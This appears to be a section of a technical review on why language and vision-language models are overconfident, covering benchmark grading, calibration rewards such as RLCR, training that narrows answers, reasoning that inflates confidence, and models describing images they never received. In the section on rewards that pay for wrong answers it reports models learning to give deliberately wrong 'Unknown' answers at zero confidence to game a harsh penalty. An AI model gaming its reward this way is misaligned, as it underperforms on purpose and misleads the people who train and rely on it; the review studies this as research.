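A conformal threshold compensates for overconfidence but does not explain it. Researchers have looked for causes in how benchmarks grade answers, what training rewards, and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They have also tried remedies for each, and how well a remedy works is evidence about the cause.

### Grading that rewards guesses

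Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ averages $p$ points by answering and zero by abstaining, so even a wild guess raises its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff, as similar marking does in human exams. They later published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks graded this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam also records stated confidence, but its leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

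The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0, then answering is worthwhile when

$$p-\lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the evaluator sets the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

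$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but with that penalty it pays to answer at anything above 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in the prompt, because a model can't respond sensibly to an unstated penalty. They would also rather change popular benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming, than add further specialised tests of false answers. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

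The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could guess at every question and write "10%" beside each guess without lowering its score. The grading also doesn't make false answers unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Grading affects a model only if developers use the scores to train it or to choose between versions of it. Changing the reward in training is therefore a more direct test.

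### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For maths and programming, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in theory this reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. It also provides no incentive to correct either.

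Training on human preferences may push confidence up more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward by sounding sure. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was better calibrated before this kind of training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a remedy called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

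$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating $q = p$, which removes the last term and leaves $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

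RLCR and the grading penalty are closely related. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold $t$ at random, favouring low values with a density of $2(1-t)$, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$. Averaged over thresholds, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove more generally that other ways of weighting the thresholds give other rewards that encourage both accuracy and calibrated confidence.

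Puri and colleagues compared RLCR with right-or-wrong rewards on their three text-only datasets, using Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the result for right-or-wrong rewards, then for RLCR:

| | Medical diagnosis | Questions with missing paragraphs | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% / 55% | 19% / 17% | 29% / 27% |
| Calibration error | 34 / 2 | 48 / 13 | 56 / 53 |
| Brier score | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.55 / 0.53 |

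RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on diagnosis, greatly reduced it on the questions with missing paragraphs, and hardly changed it on programming. Accuracy rose or fell by a few points.

RLCR's Brier scores suggest that the model mostly learned how high its confidence should be on average, and little about which answers were wrong. A model with 55% accuracy that states 55% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, and one with 17% accuracy that always states 17% would score 0.14. RLCR's scores are about the same, at 0.24 and 0.16.

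The comparison also provides little evidence about whether right-or-wrong rewards raised confidence, because both versions had been through reinforcement learning. The version with right-or-wrong rewards never had to state its confidence during training, so it may already have been overconfident before reinforcement learning.

In a broader comparison, Tan, Lin and colleagues trained three small text models with various rewards and asked for a confidence with each answer. Rewards based only on whether the answer was right produced the most overconfident models. On BigMath, a set of maths problems, RLCR's reward left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated. Rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence generally moved the models further towards underconfidence, as the theory predicts. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, another maths set, where the model often broke the required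 answer format.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the confidence penalty is too large, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt. When the reward subtracts twice the squared error, an honest model with probability $p$ of being right can earn at most $p-2p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.12 points by trying, but could avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

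Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions from which they had removed two of the source passages at random, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
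| Minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only, nothing for being right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which might look like an improvement if judged only by calibration error.

The incentive does not predict exactly when a model will give up. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on BigMath hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model got right only 32% of the time. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, including easy problems, where it was 53% with right-or-wrong rewards. Once a model starts giving up on hard problems, it may also give up on ones it could have solved.

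A reward can also lower accuracy without giving credit for wrong answers. One of the rewards that in theory encourage honest effort weights all thresholds equally, and it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Tan, Lin and colleagues describe accuracy under such rewards as largely similar to accuracy under right-or-wrong rewards. That is true of the other rewards of this kind, but not of this result.

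### Training can remove rare right answers

Right-or-wrong rewards can also change which answers appear when someone samples a model repeatedly. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems and drew 256 samples per test problem before and after training. The last column gives results for a remedy called base anchoring:

| $k$ | pass@k before training | After ordinary training | After training with base anchoring |
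|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but the advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and pass@256 ended 0.8 points below the original model's. That drop is small, but it was below the original in all three training runs. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. Zhou cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found losses at large $k$ across several model families, training methods and kinds of task.

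The training method draws eight responses to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If $p$ is the chance that a single response is right, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10%, 92% when $p$ is 1% and 98% when $p$ is 0.2%. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model's answers less varied in general, so the model can stop producing a rare right answer before training rewards it.

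If so, the losses should be concentrated on problems the original model could solve, but only rarely. Zhou looked at problems with a $p$ between roughly 0.2% and 10%. On these, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 39 points and reduced the variety of the model's answers, measured by entropy, to 19% of its original level. The size of the loss is uncertain, however. The paper reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups, so the two counts cannot describe the same set of problems.

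Base anchoring tests the explanation by changing how the model is trained on rarely solved problems. It draws eight responses from the original model and, if none is right, replaces the usual training on that problem with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's probabilities. This kept 71% of the variety on the rarely solved problems and prevented the loss in pass@256. Leaving the same problems out of training raised pass@256 to 70.5%, and protecting randomly chosen problems raised it to 69.7%. Each of these controls was run only once, but they suggest that the choice of protected problems matters. All the results are for maths and a single model.

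The loss of variety affects any measure based on agreement, though Zhou did not measure confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. If training makes it give one of those wrong answers every time, agreement rises to 1.0 and the right answer disappears from the answer set.

### Training a model to give several answers

Another response to narrowing is to reward a whole set of answers. In the multi-answer training that Puri and colleagues developed, the model reasons once and then writes $K$ different answers, $a_1$ to $a_K$. With $y_i$ equal to 1 if $a_i$ is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

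$$R_{\text{set}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i$$

If a question has only one right answer, the reward is 1 when the list contains it and 0 when it doesn't, so training directly raises set coverage. In a second version, the model also states a confidence $q_i$ for each answer, and the average squared error, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (q_i-y_i)^2$, is subtracted from the reward. A list with repeated answers gets no reward.

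The table compares three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer with one list of three from a model trained to give several. Each cell gives the single-answer model's result first, and neither model's reward included confidence:

| | Medical diagnosis | Questions with missing paragraphs | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per set of three | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.98 / 1.35 |
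| Accuracy of the top answer | 50% / 42% | 19% / 19% | 29% / 49% |

Puri and colleagues call the first row "coverage", but it counts the right answers in a set, so a set with three working programs scores 3. It equals set coverage only when a question has one right answer, as in the middle column. The 0.17 in that column looks too low, because it is below the 19% accuracy of a single answer. The real gain in set coverage in that column is probably no more than 8 points.

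The multi-answer model also gave more varied answers, with about eight different diagnoses among 30 for the same patient, compared with about four from the single-answer model. Writing three diagnoses in one list took 56% as many tokens as drawing three samples, because the samples repeated much of the same reasoning.

On diagnosis, the top answer was less accurate after the new training, falling from 50% to 42%. When the reward included confidence, it fell from 55% to 43%. The list format alone may explain the drop, because when Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for a list of three, its top answer was also right 42% of the time. Perhaps the model divides its reasoning among several candidates. A doctor who will act on one diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model, while one who is deciding which tests to order might prefer the list.

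On diagnosis, confidence in the top answer was about as well calibrated in lists as in single answers, with errors of 1 and 2 points. On the questions with missing paragraphs, it was much worse in lists, with an error of 31 points compared with 13 for single answers. This is probably because the confidences in a list tend to add up to 1, as described in the previous section.

These results come from one small text model. The table also leaves out repeated samples from the model before training, so it can't show how much of the single-answer model's lack of variety came from its training.

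### Reasoning makes the final answer look certain

A model's confidence can also rise while it is answering. Welch and colleagues tested this by asking four open models questions about images, each with and without a prompt to reason first. They used OK-VQA, MathVista, a version of MMMU-Pro in which the question is part of the image, and Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the task is to name an animal's breed. The pet photographs served as a control because naming a breed needs little reasoning.

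Their main measure of ranking is the *prediction rejection ratio*. An evaluator discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks how quickly the error rate falls. The ratio is 1 if the score puts every wrong answer below every right one, 0 if it does no better than discarding at random, and negative if it does worse. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, then with it. Self-assessment is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct:

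| Dataset | Accuracy | Token confidence | Self-assessment | Agreement, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79% / 76% | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.26 |
| OK-VQA | 56% / 52% | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.48 |
| MathVista | 64% / 70% | 0.43 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision only | 38% / 46% | 0.45 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.43 |

Reasoning made token confidence worse at ranking in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, including those where accuracy rose. Agreement got better at ranking in 12 of the 16, and the other four were all on the pet photographs. The contrast was sharper for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. On MathVista, its accuracy was 80%, and the ratio was 0.01 for token confidence and 0.77 for agreement.

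Welch and colleagues attribute the change to what they call implicit answer conditioning, an effect Michael and colleagues also described, in which the probability of the final answer mostly reflects what is already in the reasoning. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in "3" rose as the reasoning converged on that answer, and ended higher than without reasoning.

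A masking test supports this explanation. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer while reasoning. They replaced each mention with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead:

| Condition | Rejection ratio, token confidence |
|---|---|
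| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning, random tokens blanked out | 0.21 |
| Reasoning, mentions of the answer blanked out | 0.48 |

Hiding the mentions restored most of the lost ranking ability without changing any answer. Reasoning length does not explain the effect, since confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer. The test was less clear on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens made ranking much worse, perhaps because it broke the mathematical argument.

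Raising every answer's confidence by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged, but reasoning pushes most of the probabilities into a narrow range near 1, their maximum. The small differences that remain may reflect how firmly the model worded its reasoning more than how likely each answer is to be right.

Reasoning affected calibration less uniformly. It raised the calibration error of token confidence in 13 of the 16 combinations, in one case from 5 to 20 points, but lowered the error of agreement in all 16. Agreement was still poorly calibrated on the vision-only MMMU-Pro questions, where its error with reasoning ranged from 28 to 54 points. Gemma 3 4B had the 54-point error and got only 20% of the questions right. Underconfidence can't contribute more than a model's accuracy, here 20 points, so at least 34 of the 54 points must come from overconfidence.

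### Why agreement ranks well but misses repeated errors

The finding that agreement holds up under reasoning seems to conflict with Althoubi's results. On text questions, Althoubi found that reasoning raised the collision index (the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match) and made agreement slightly worse at ranking. Both results can be true because a ranking measure averages over all errors, and only some errors are repeated.

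Suppose every right answer is unanimous, and that wrong answers are either unanimous or varied. Agreement then places the varied errors below all the right answers but can't separate the unanimous errors from them. The table shows what reasoning might do to two models that each answer 100 questions (the figures are invented):

| | Right | Wrong, varied | Wrong, unanimous | AUROC of agreement | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
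|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, no reasoning | 60 | 10 | 30 | 63% | 33% |
| Model C, reasoning | 70 | 20 | 10 | 83% | 13% |
| Model D, no reasoning | 80 | 15 | 5 | 88% | 6% |
| Model D, reasoning | 90 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 5% |

Without reasoning, Model C repeats most of its mistakes across samples, while Model D rarely does. Reasoning can lead Model C's samples to an answer in different ways, so some of its repeated mistakes start to vary and agreement ranks its answers more accurately. In Model D, reasoning corrects the errors that vary and leaves the unanimous ones. The remaining errors are therefore more consistent across samples and AUROC falls, although a unanimous answer is at least as likely to be correct as before.

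Some of the visual results look like Model C. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was about 38% accurate on the vision-only MMMU-Pro questions, and its agreement had a calibration error of 53 points. If that error was all overconfidence, average agreement was about 91%, so the model nearly always repeated its answer, right or wrong. Althoubi's text models started with an AUROC of almost 90%, which is more like Model D. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Welch and colleagues did not measure how often wrong answers matched.

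Every row of the table includes unanimous errors, so even when agreement is the best available score for deciding which answers to check first, it can fail to flag a unanimous answer that is wrong.

### When reasoning improves calibration

Some evidence links reasoning to better calibration. The reasoning models in LifeEval had much lower calibration errors than the other models, and Welch and colleagues cite a text-only study by Yoon and colleagues (2025) in which slow, deliberate reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence. Both findings concern confidence that a model states, which may avoid the problem with token probabilities because the model can account for its own uncertainty.

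Mei and colleagues found that the effect of longer reasoning on calibration depends on whether it makes answers more accurate. They tested four early reasoning models on five sets of text questions and varied the amount of reasoning for two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy hardly improved and calibration error rose. If a model never learned a fact, such as a date, reasoning longer can't supply it and can produce more arguments for a wrong answer.

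Even the GPQA result is compatible with rising confidence. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, stated confidence must have risen by about 5 points, and calibration improved because accuracy rose by more, about 11 points.

Mei and colleagues also tried having models review their own reasoning. In a new session, the model received the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer, and gave a new confidence level without changing the answer. In one example, a model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The review found that the date rested on guesses about the artists' lives, and the model lowered its confidence to 20%.

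Asking the models neutrally to reconsider their answers raised the average calibration error slightly, while asking them to find flaws lowered it. Reviewing helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four at the start, more overconfident. Asking for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, and calibration error doesn't measure whether the reviews identified the incorrect ones.

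In the image tests by Welch and colleagues, the runs with reasoning also had the model reason about whether its answer was right before saying "yes" or "no". For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning raised the rejection ratio of self-assessment from 0.49 to 0.71 on MathVista but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.32 on the pet photographs. A written check can catch a mistake in a calculation, but it seems much less useful for judging what a picture shows.

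## How weak use of the image raises confidence

Checking a model's written reasoning does not show whether the model read the image correctly. A model can misread the image and reason soundly from the misreading, or ignore the image and answer with what is usually true. In either case, it can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### An animal with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested how well five models could count the legs in pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. Random miscounting would have produced a wider spread of wrong numbers.

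An example with invented figures shows why such an answer can come with high confidence. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 pictures of birds show two legs and the other shows three. Before the model uses the image, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of two. If the vision encoder preserves the legs clearly, the image might favour three by 10,000 to 1. The combined odds are then about 10 to 1 for three, so the model should answer "three" with 91% confidence. If the encoder blurs the legs and the image favours three by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are about 200 to 1 for two, so the model should answer "two" with 99.5% confidence.

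That confidence would be well calibrated on ordinary photographs, but on a test containing only pictures of three-legged birds, the same model would be 99.5% confident and always wrong. So part of the overconfidence on such tests comes from how the test items were chosen, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

A misreading of the image can also pass unnoticed into later steps. If a model is shown a bird with three legs and asked how many legs three of these birds have in total, it might write that each bird has two legs and that three times two is six. The right answer is nine, but a check of the reasoning finds no error because the multiplication is correct.

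*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) tested a wider range of such pictures with 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. On the anomalies, people scored 87% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 44%. Only three of the 23 model configurations beat the 28% expected from random choice. The wrong options included the stereotyped answer, which helps to explain scores below chance. Scores may also have been low because every question offered "Not Sure", which was never the right answer, so a cautious model would score badly.

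Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark without the request and 54.3% to 54.9% with it.

### Answering without the image

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models relied on the image or the text when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. They made four versions of each question by combining either the real image or a black one with either the original options or altered ones. The altered options kept the right answer but were in a different order and included new wrong answers from similar questions. A model answered each version ten times so that its success probability could be estimated. The model was using the image if this probability drops when the image is black, and relying on the text if it stays the same.

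The two models in the study, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, invented findings when given a black image. Asked to diagnose a cancer, MedGemma described a solid mass and concluded that it was kidney cancer. The models sometimes chose the right option anyway, because they could answer from general medical knowledge or by elimination. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

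Even with the real images, stated confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On OmniMedVQA, a collection of medical image questions, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 59% of questions correctly, and its confidence averaged 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading commercial models also describe images they were never given. They scored highly on general and medical benchmarks without any images, and one model trained for the study ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark, also without images. Scores fell markedly when the models were told that there was no image and asked to guess. The models had the same information in both cases, so the instruction changed how they used it. A high score on an image benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model used the images.

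*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that training permits this behaviour. The training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so a model that invents an image is never corrected for it. On many questions, ignoring the image also costs the model little. With the usual training loss, the most that the image can save is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty about the answer $A$, given the question $Q$ alone or together with the image $V$. For the bird question above, the uncertainty from the text alone is only 0.008, compared with 0.69 for a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Learning to count birds' legs would therefore barely reduce the loss.

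Across the paper's ten subject areas, the image raised models' accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. At least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. This 46% resembles pass@5 across models, so a typical single model would score lower.

The paper also suggests that a model replaces a missing image with a typical one from its training data. People tend to collect and publish images that show something notable, so an imagined scan is likely to show disease. Asadi's results fit this idea, since the findings the models invented were biased towards disease.

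### Confidence in fog and on blank images

If confidence depended on visual evidence, it should fall as the image degrades. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this by adding simulated fog to 1,000 photographs. They marked an object in each photograph with a red box and asked five small open models to identify it from four options. In the thickest fog, visibility was about two metres:

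| Model | Accuracy, clear image | Accuracy, thickest fog | Token confidence, thickest fog | Stated confidence, thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | – |

A plain grey image gave almost the same results as the thickest fog. Four of the models were highly confident while doing little better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-2B's token confidence predicted its errors very well in light fog (AUROC 98%) but only slightly better than chance in the thickest fog (53%).

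Answering with what is usually true does not fully explain these results. Fauzan and Surya chose the incorrect answer options so that always picking the most common kind of object would be right only 29% of the time. A model with no visual evidence therefore had no good reason to be 80% confident in any option, unlike in the bird example, where high confidence comes from a reasonable expectation.

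The models could still respond to the fog when the prompt offered a suitable option. With visibility at about eight metres, the four confident models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% to 97% of the questions. When the option was shortened to "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it 53% of the time, compared with 85% with the longer wording.

Other changes to the prompt were less useful. Two models were asked to give a low number if the image was unclear, but their stated confidence stayed at 90% or more. On yes-or-no questions about the object, the four confident models rarely abstained. In the thickest fog they nearly always answered "No", with token confidence of 92% or higher. How often the models abstain therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked. The models had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. They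 may also not apply to larger models.

Other studies of damaged images support this. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 test conditions, including one with dim images where its accuracy was 22%. *MoHoBench* (2025) found that adding noise to images generally made models less likely to refuse questions that could not be answered from the image. In a sample from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tested commercial models, Claude's confidence fell as an image became more blurred but remained too high.

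Errors of this kind are more common on some tests than others. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* looked at the 20% of each model's answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading images, 25% to 30% of these answers for most models were wrong but had above-median confidence. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the figure was 5% to 15%.

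Newer and larger models do use images on some tasks. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B mark up images while they reasoned, then sometimes returned misleading versions. On questions about 3D scenes, this lowered average accuracy from 64% to 50%, so the models must have relied on the marked images. Over all 1,200 questions, average accuracy fell only from 45% to 43%. The study measured accuracy rather than confidence, so it does not show whether the models detected that the images were misleading.

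### VL-Calibration

A single confidence score cannot show whether a model doubts what it saw or how it reasoned. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore train models to give separate scores. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and answers. It then rates its visual confidence, $c_{\text{vis}}$, and its reasoning confidence, $c_{\text{reas}}$, from 0 to 10. After rescaling both to between 0 and 1, the method combines them with a harmonic mean:

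$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The combined confidence is low if either score is low. If the model gives 0.2 for seeing and 1 for reasoning, the combined confidence is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training the visual score is difficult because the data do not say whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty in three steps:

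1. Hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much the model's token probabilities for its description change. This change, $D$, is large if the description depends on the image.
2. Measure the average entropy, $H$, of the token probabilities with the full image. It is low if the model strongly favours one wording.
3. Compute $S = \log D - \log H$, with a small constant added to $D$ and $H$ to keep the logarithms finite. The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its wording.

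The method then rescales $S$ within each training batch to a value $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ as the answer's grade (1 or 0), the reward is

$$R = y-2(\Phi-y)^2-0.4(c_{\text{vis}}-\tilde S)^2$$

When an answer is wrong, training also penalises the least certain words in the description up to 10% more, and the most certain up to 10% less.

The visual target is only a rough guide. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, and the certainty estimate distinguished the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 75%. The rescaling also centres the target near one half in every batch, even if all the descriptions are right, so the target measures how certain a description is relative to others in the batch, not how likely it is to be correct.

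The reward subtracts twice the squared error in combined confidence, so the model could in theory get a higher reward by giving up on hard questions, as Tan, Lin and colleagues found with a similar penalty. There is no clear sign of this, since average accuracy rose on all thirteen benchmarks compared with the untrained models. However, averages could hide it on the hardest questions.

The table gives averages over the thirteen benchmarks, most of which test visual maths. The strongest earlier method was RLCR, the calibration reward described in the previous section:

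| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 52% | 42 |
| Strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 69% | 17 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 76% | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 55% | 40 |
| Strongest earlier method | 73.1% | 67% | 17 |
| VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 76% | 7 |

The gain over RLCR is better evidence for the method than the gain over the untrained models, whose calibration errors are hard to interpret. On Geo3K, a geometry benchmark, the untrained 4B model got 51% right but had a calibration error of 77, more than overconfidence alone could produce.

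Splitting the confidence score helped little by itself. With the 4B model, RLCR had a calibration error of 16.7, and using separate scores reduced it only to 16.4. Training the visual score with the certainty estimate lowered it to 12.1, and adjusting the penalties on individual words lowered it to 9.8.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, which made its questions unanswerable. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, compared with a fall from 94% to 53% with RLCR and from 83% to 22% with VL-Calibration. This is strong evidence that the trained model's confidence depends on having an image, but a missing image is easier to notice than a misread detail. In a manual review of 1,000 samples from the trained model, visual mistakes were still the main cause of confident wrong answers.

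*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether the confidence also depends on what the model writes. Researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and compared the probabilities the model gave each confidence score before and after the swap. The probabilities barely changed in about 40% of cases for the untrained 4B model and in 82% to 90% for the VL-Calibration version.

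The image was still available in this test, so a model that relied on the image over a false description would show the same pattern. But replacing the answer also made little difference in 78% to 89% of cases after training, up from 58% to 72% before. Hiding all the reasoning lowered the untrained 8B model's confidence by 8 points on average but raised the trained version's by 2. Training may have taught the model to judge how hard a question is and whether an image is present, but not to check its own reading, which would fit the results of both studies.

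The improvement was smaller on some unfamiliar questions. The trained 4B model had a calibration error of 2.6 on new questions from the same source as its training data. On MMMU-Pro, its error was 33.5, almost the same as the 34.0 from the best earlier method. The 8B model's error on MMMU-Pro was 22.0, compared with 35.7.

### The medical training method

Senoglu and colleagues use their four versions of each question to train confidence directly. Let $a$ be the share of ten answers that were right on one version, and $c$ the model's confidence. In simplified form, the training loss is

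$$\lambda(c-a)^2+(1-\lambda)\left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2+\alpha\left[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\right]^2+\beta K$$

The first term moves confidence towards accuracy, and the second pulls it towards 50% to discourage extreme values. The third term compares two versions, $j$ and $k$, that differ only in the image or only in the options. If accuracy drops by 40 points when the image is blacked out, confidence should drop by 40 points too. The last term, $K$, penalises changes to the model's answer probabilities, so that learning to state confidence does not damage its medical knowledge.

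For MedGemma, the weights were $\lambda = 0.2$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With the first two terms alone, the loss would be lowest at a confidence of $0.2a+0.4$, which is always between 40% and 60%. The comparison term widens this range. Suppose the model is always right with the real image and right 25% of the time with a black one, whatever the options. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 84% with the real image and 21% with the black one.

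But if the model is right 25% of the time on all four versions, the comparison term has no effect and the loss is lowest at a confidence of 45%. The loss therefore encourages overconfidence on hard questions where the image does not help.

The researchers trained both models on 4,000 OmniMedVQA questions, then tested them on new questions from OmniMedVQA and on two unfamiliar datasets. Each cell gives the result before training, then after:

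| Dataset | MedGemma, calibration error | MedGemma, AUROC | Qwen2-VL, calibration error | Qwen2-VL, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 14.6 / 18.4 | 63% / 93% | 38.1 / 13.6 | 57% / 88% |
| PMC-VQA (unfamiliar) | 44.5 / 9.7 | 53% / 64% | 50.4 / 5.8 | 52% / 70% |
| MedXpertQA (unfamiliar, hardest) | 65.6 / 18.4 | 49% / 51% | 79.0 / 31.4 | 50% / 49% |

On the familiar dataset, both models became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although MedGemma's calibration error rose. On the unfamiliar datasets, calibration error fell sharply, but the separation of right from wrong answers improved much less and stayed at chance on MedXpertQA. MedGemma's Brier scores on these two datasets were 0.243 and 0.257, close to the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence in every answer. Much of its improvement there could therefore come from lower confidence in general.

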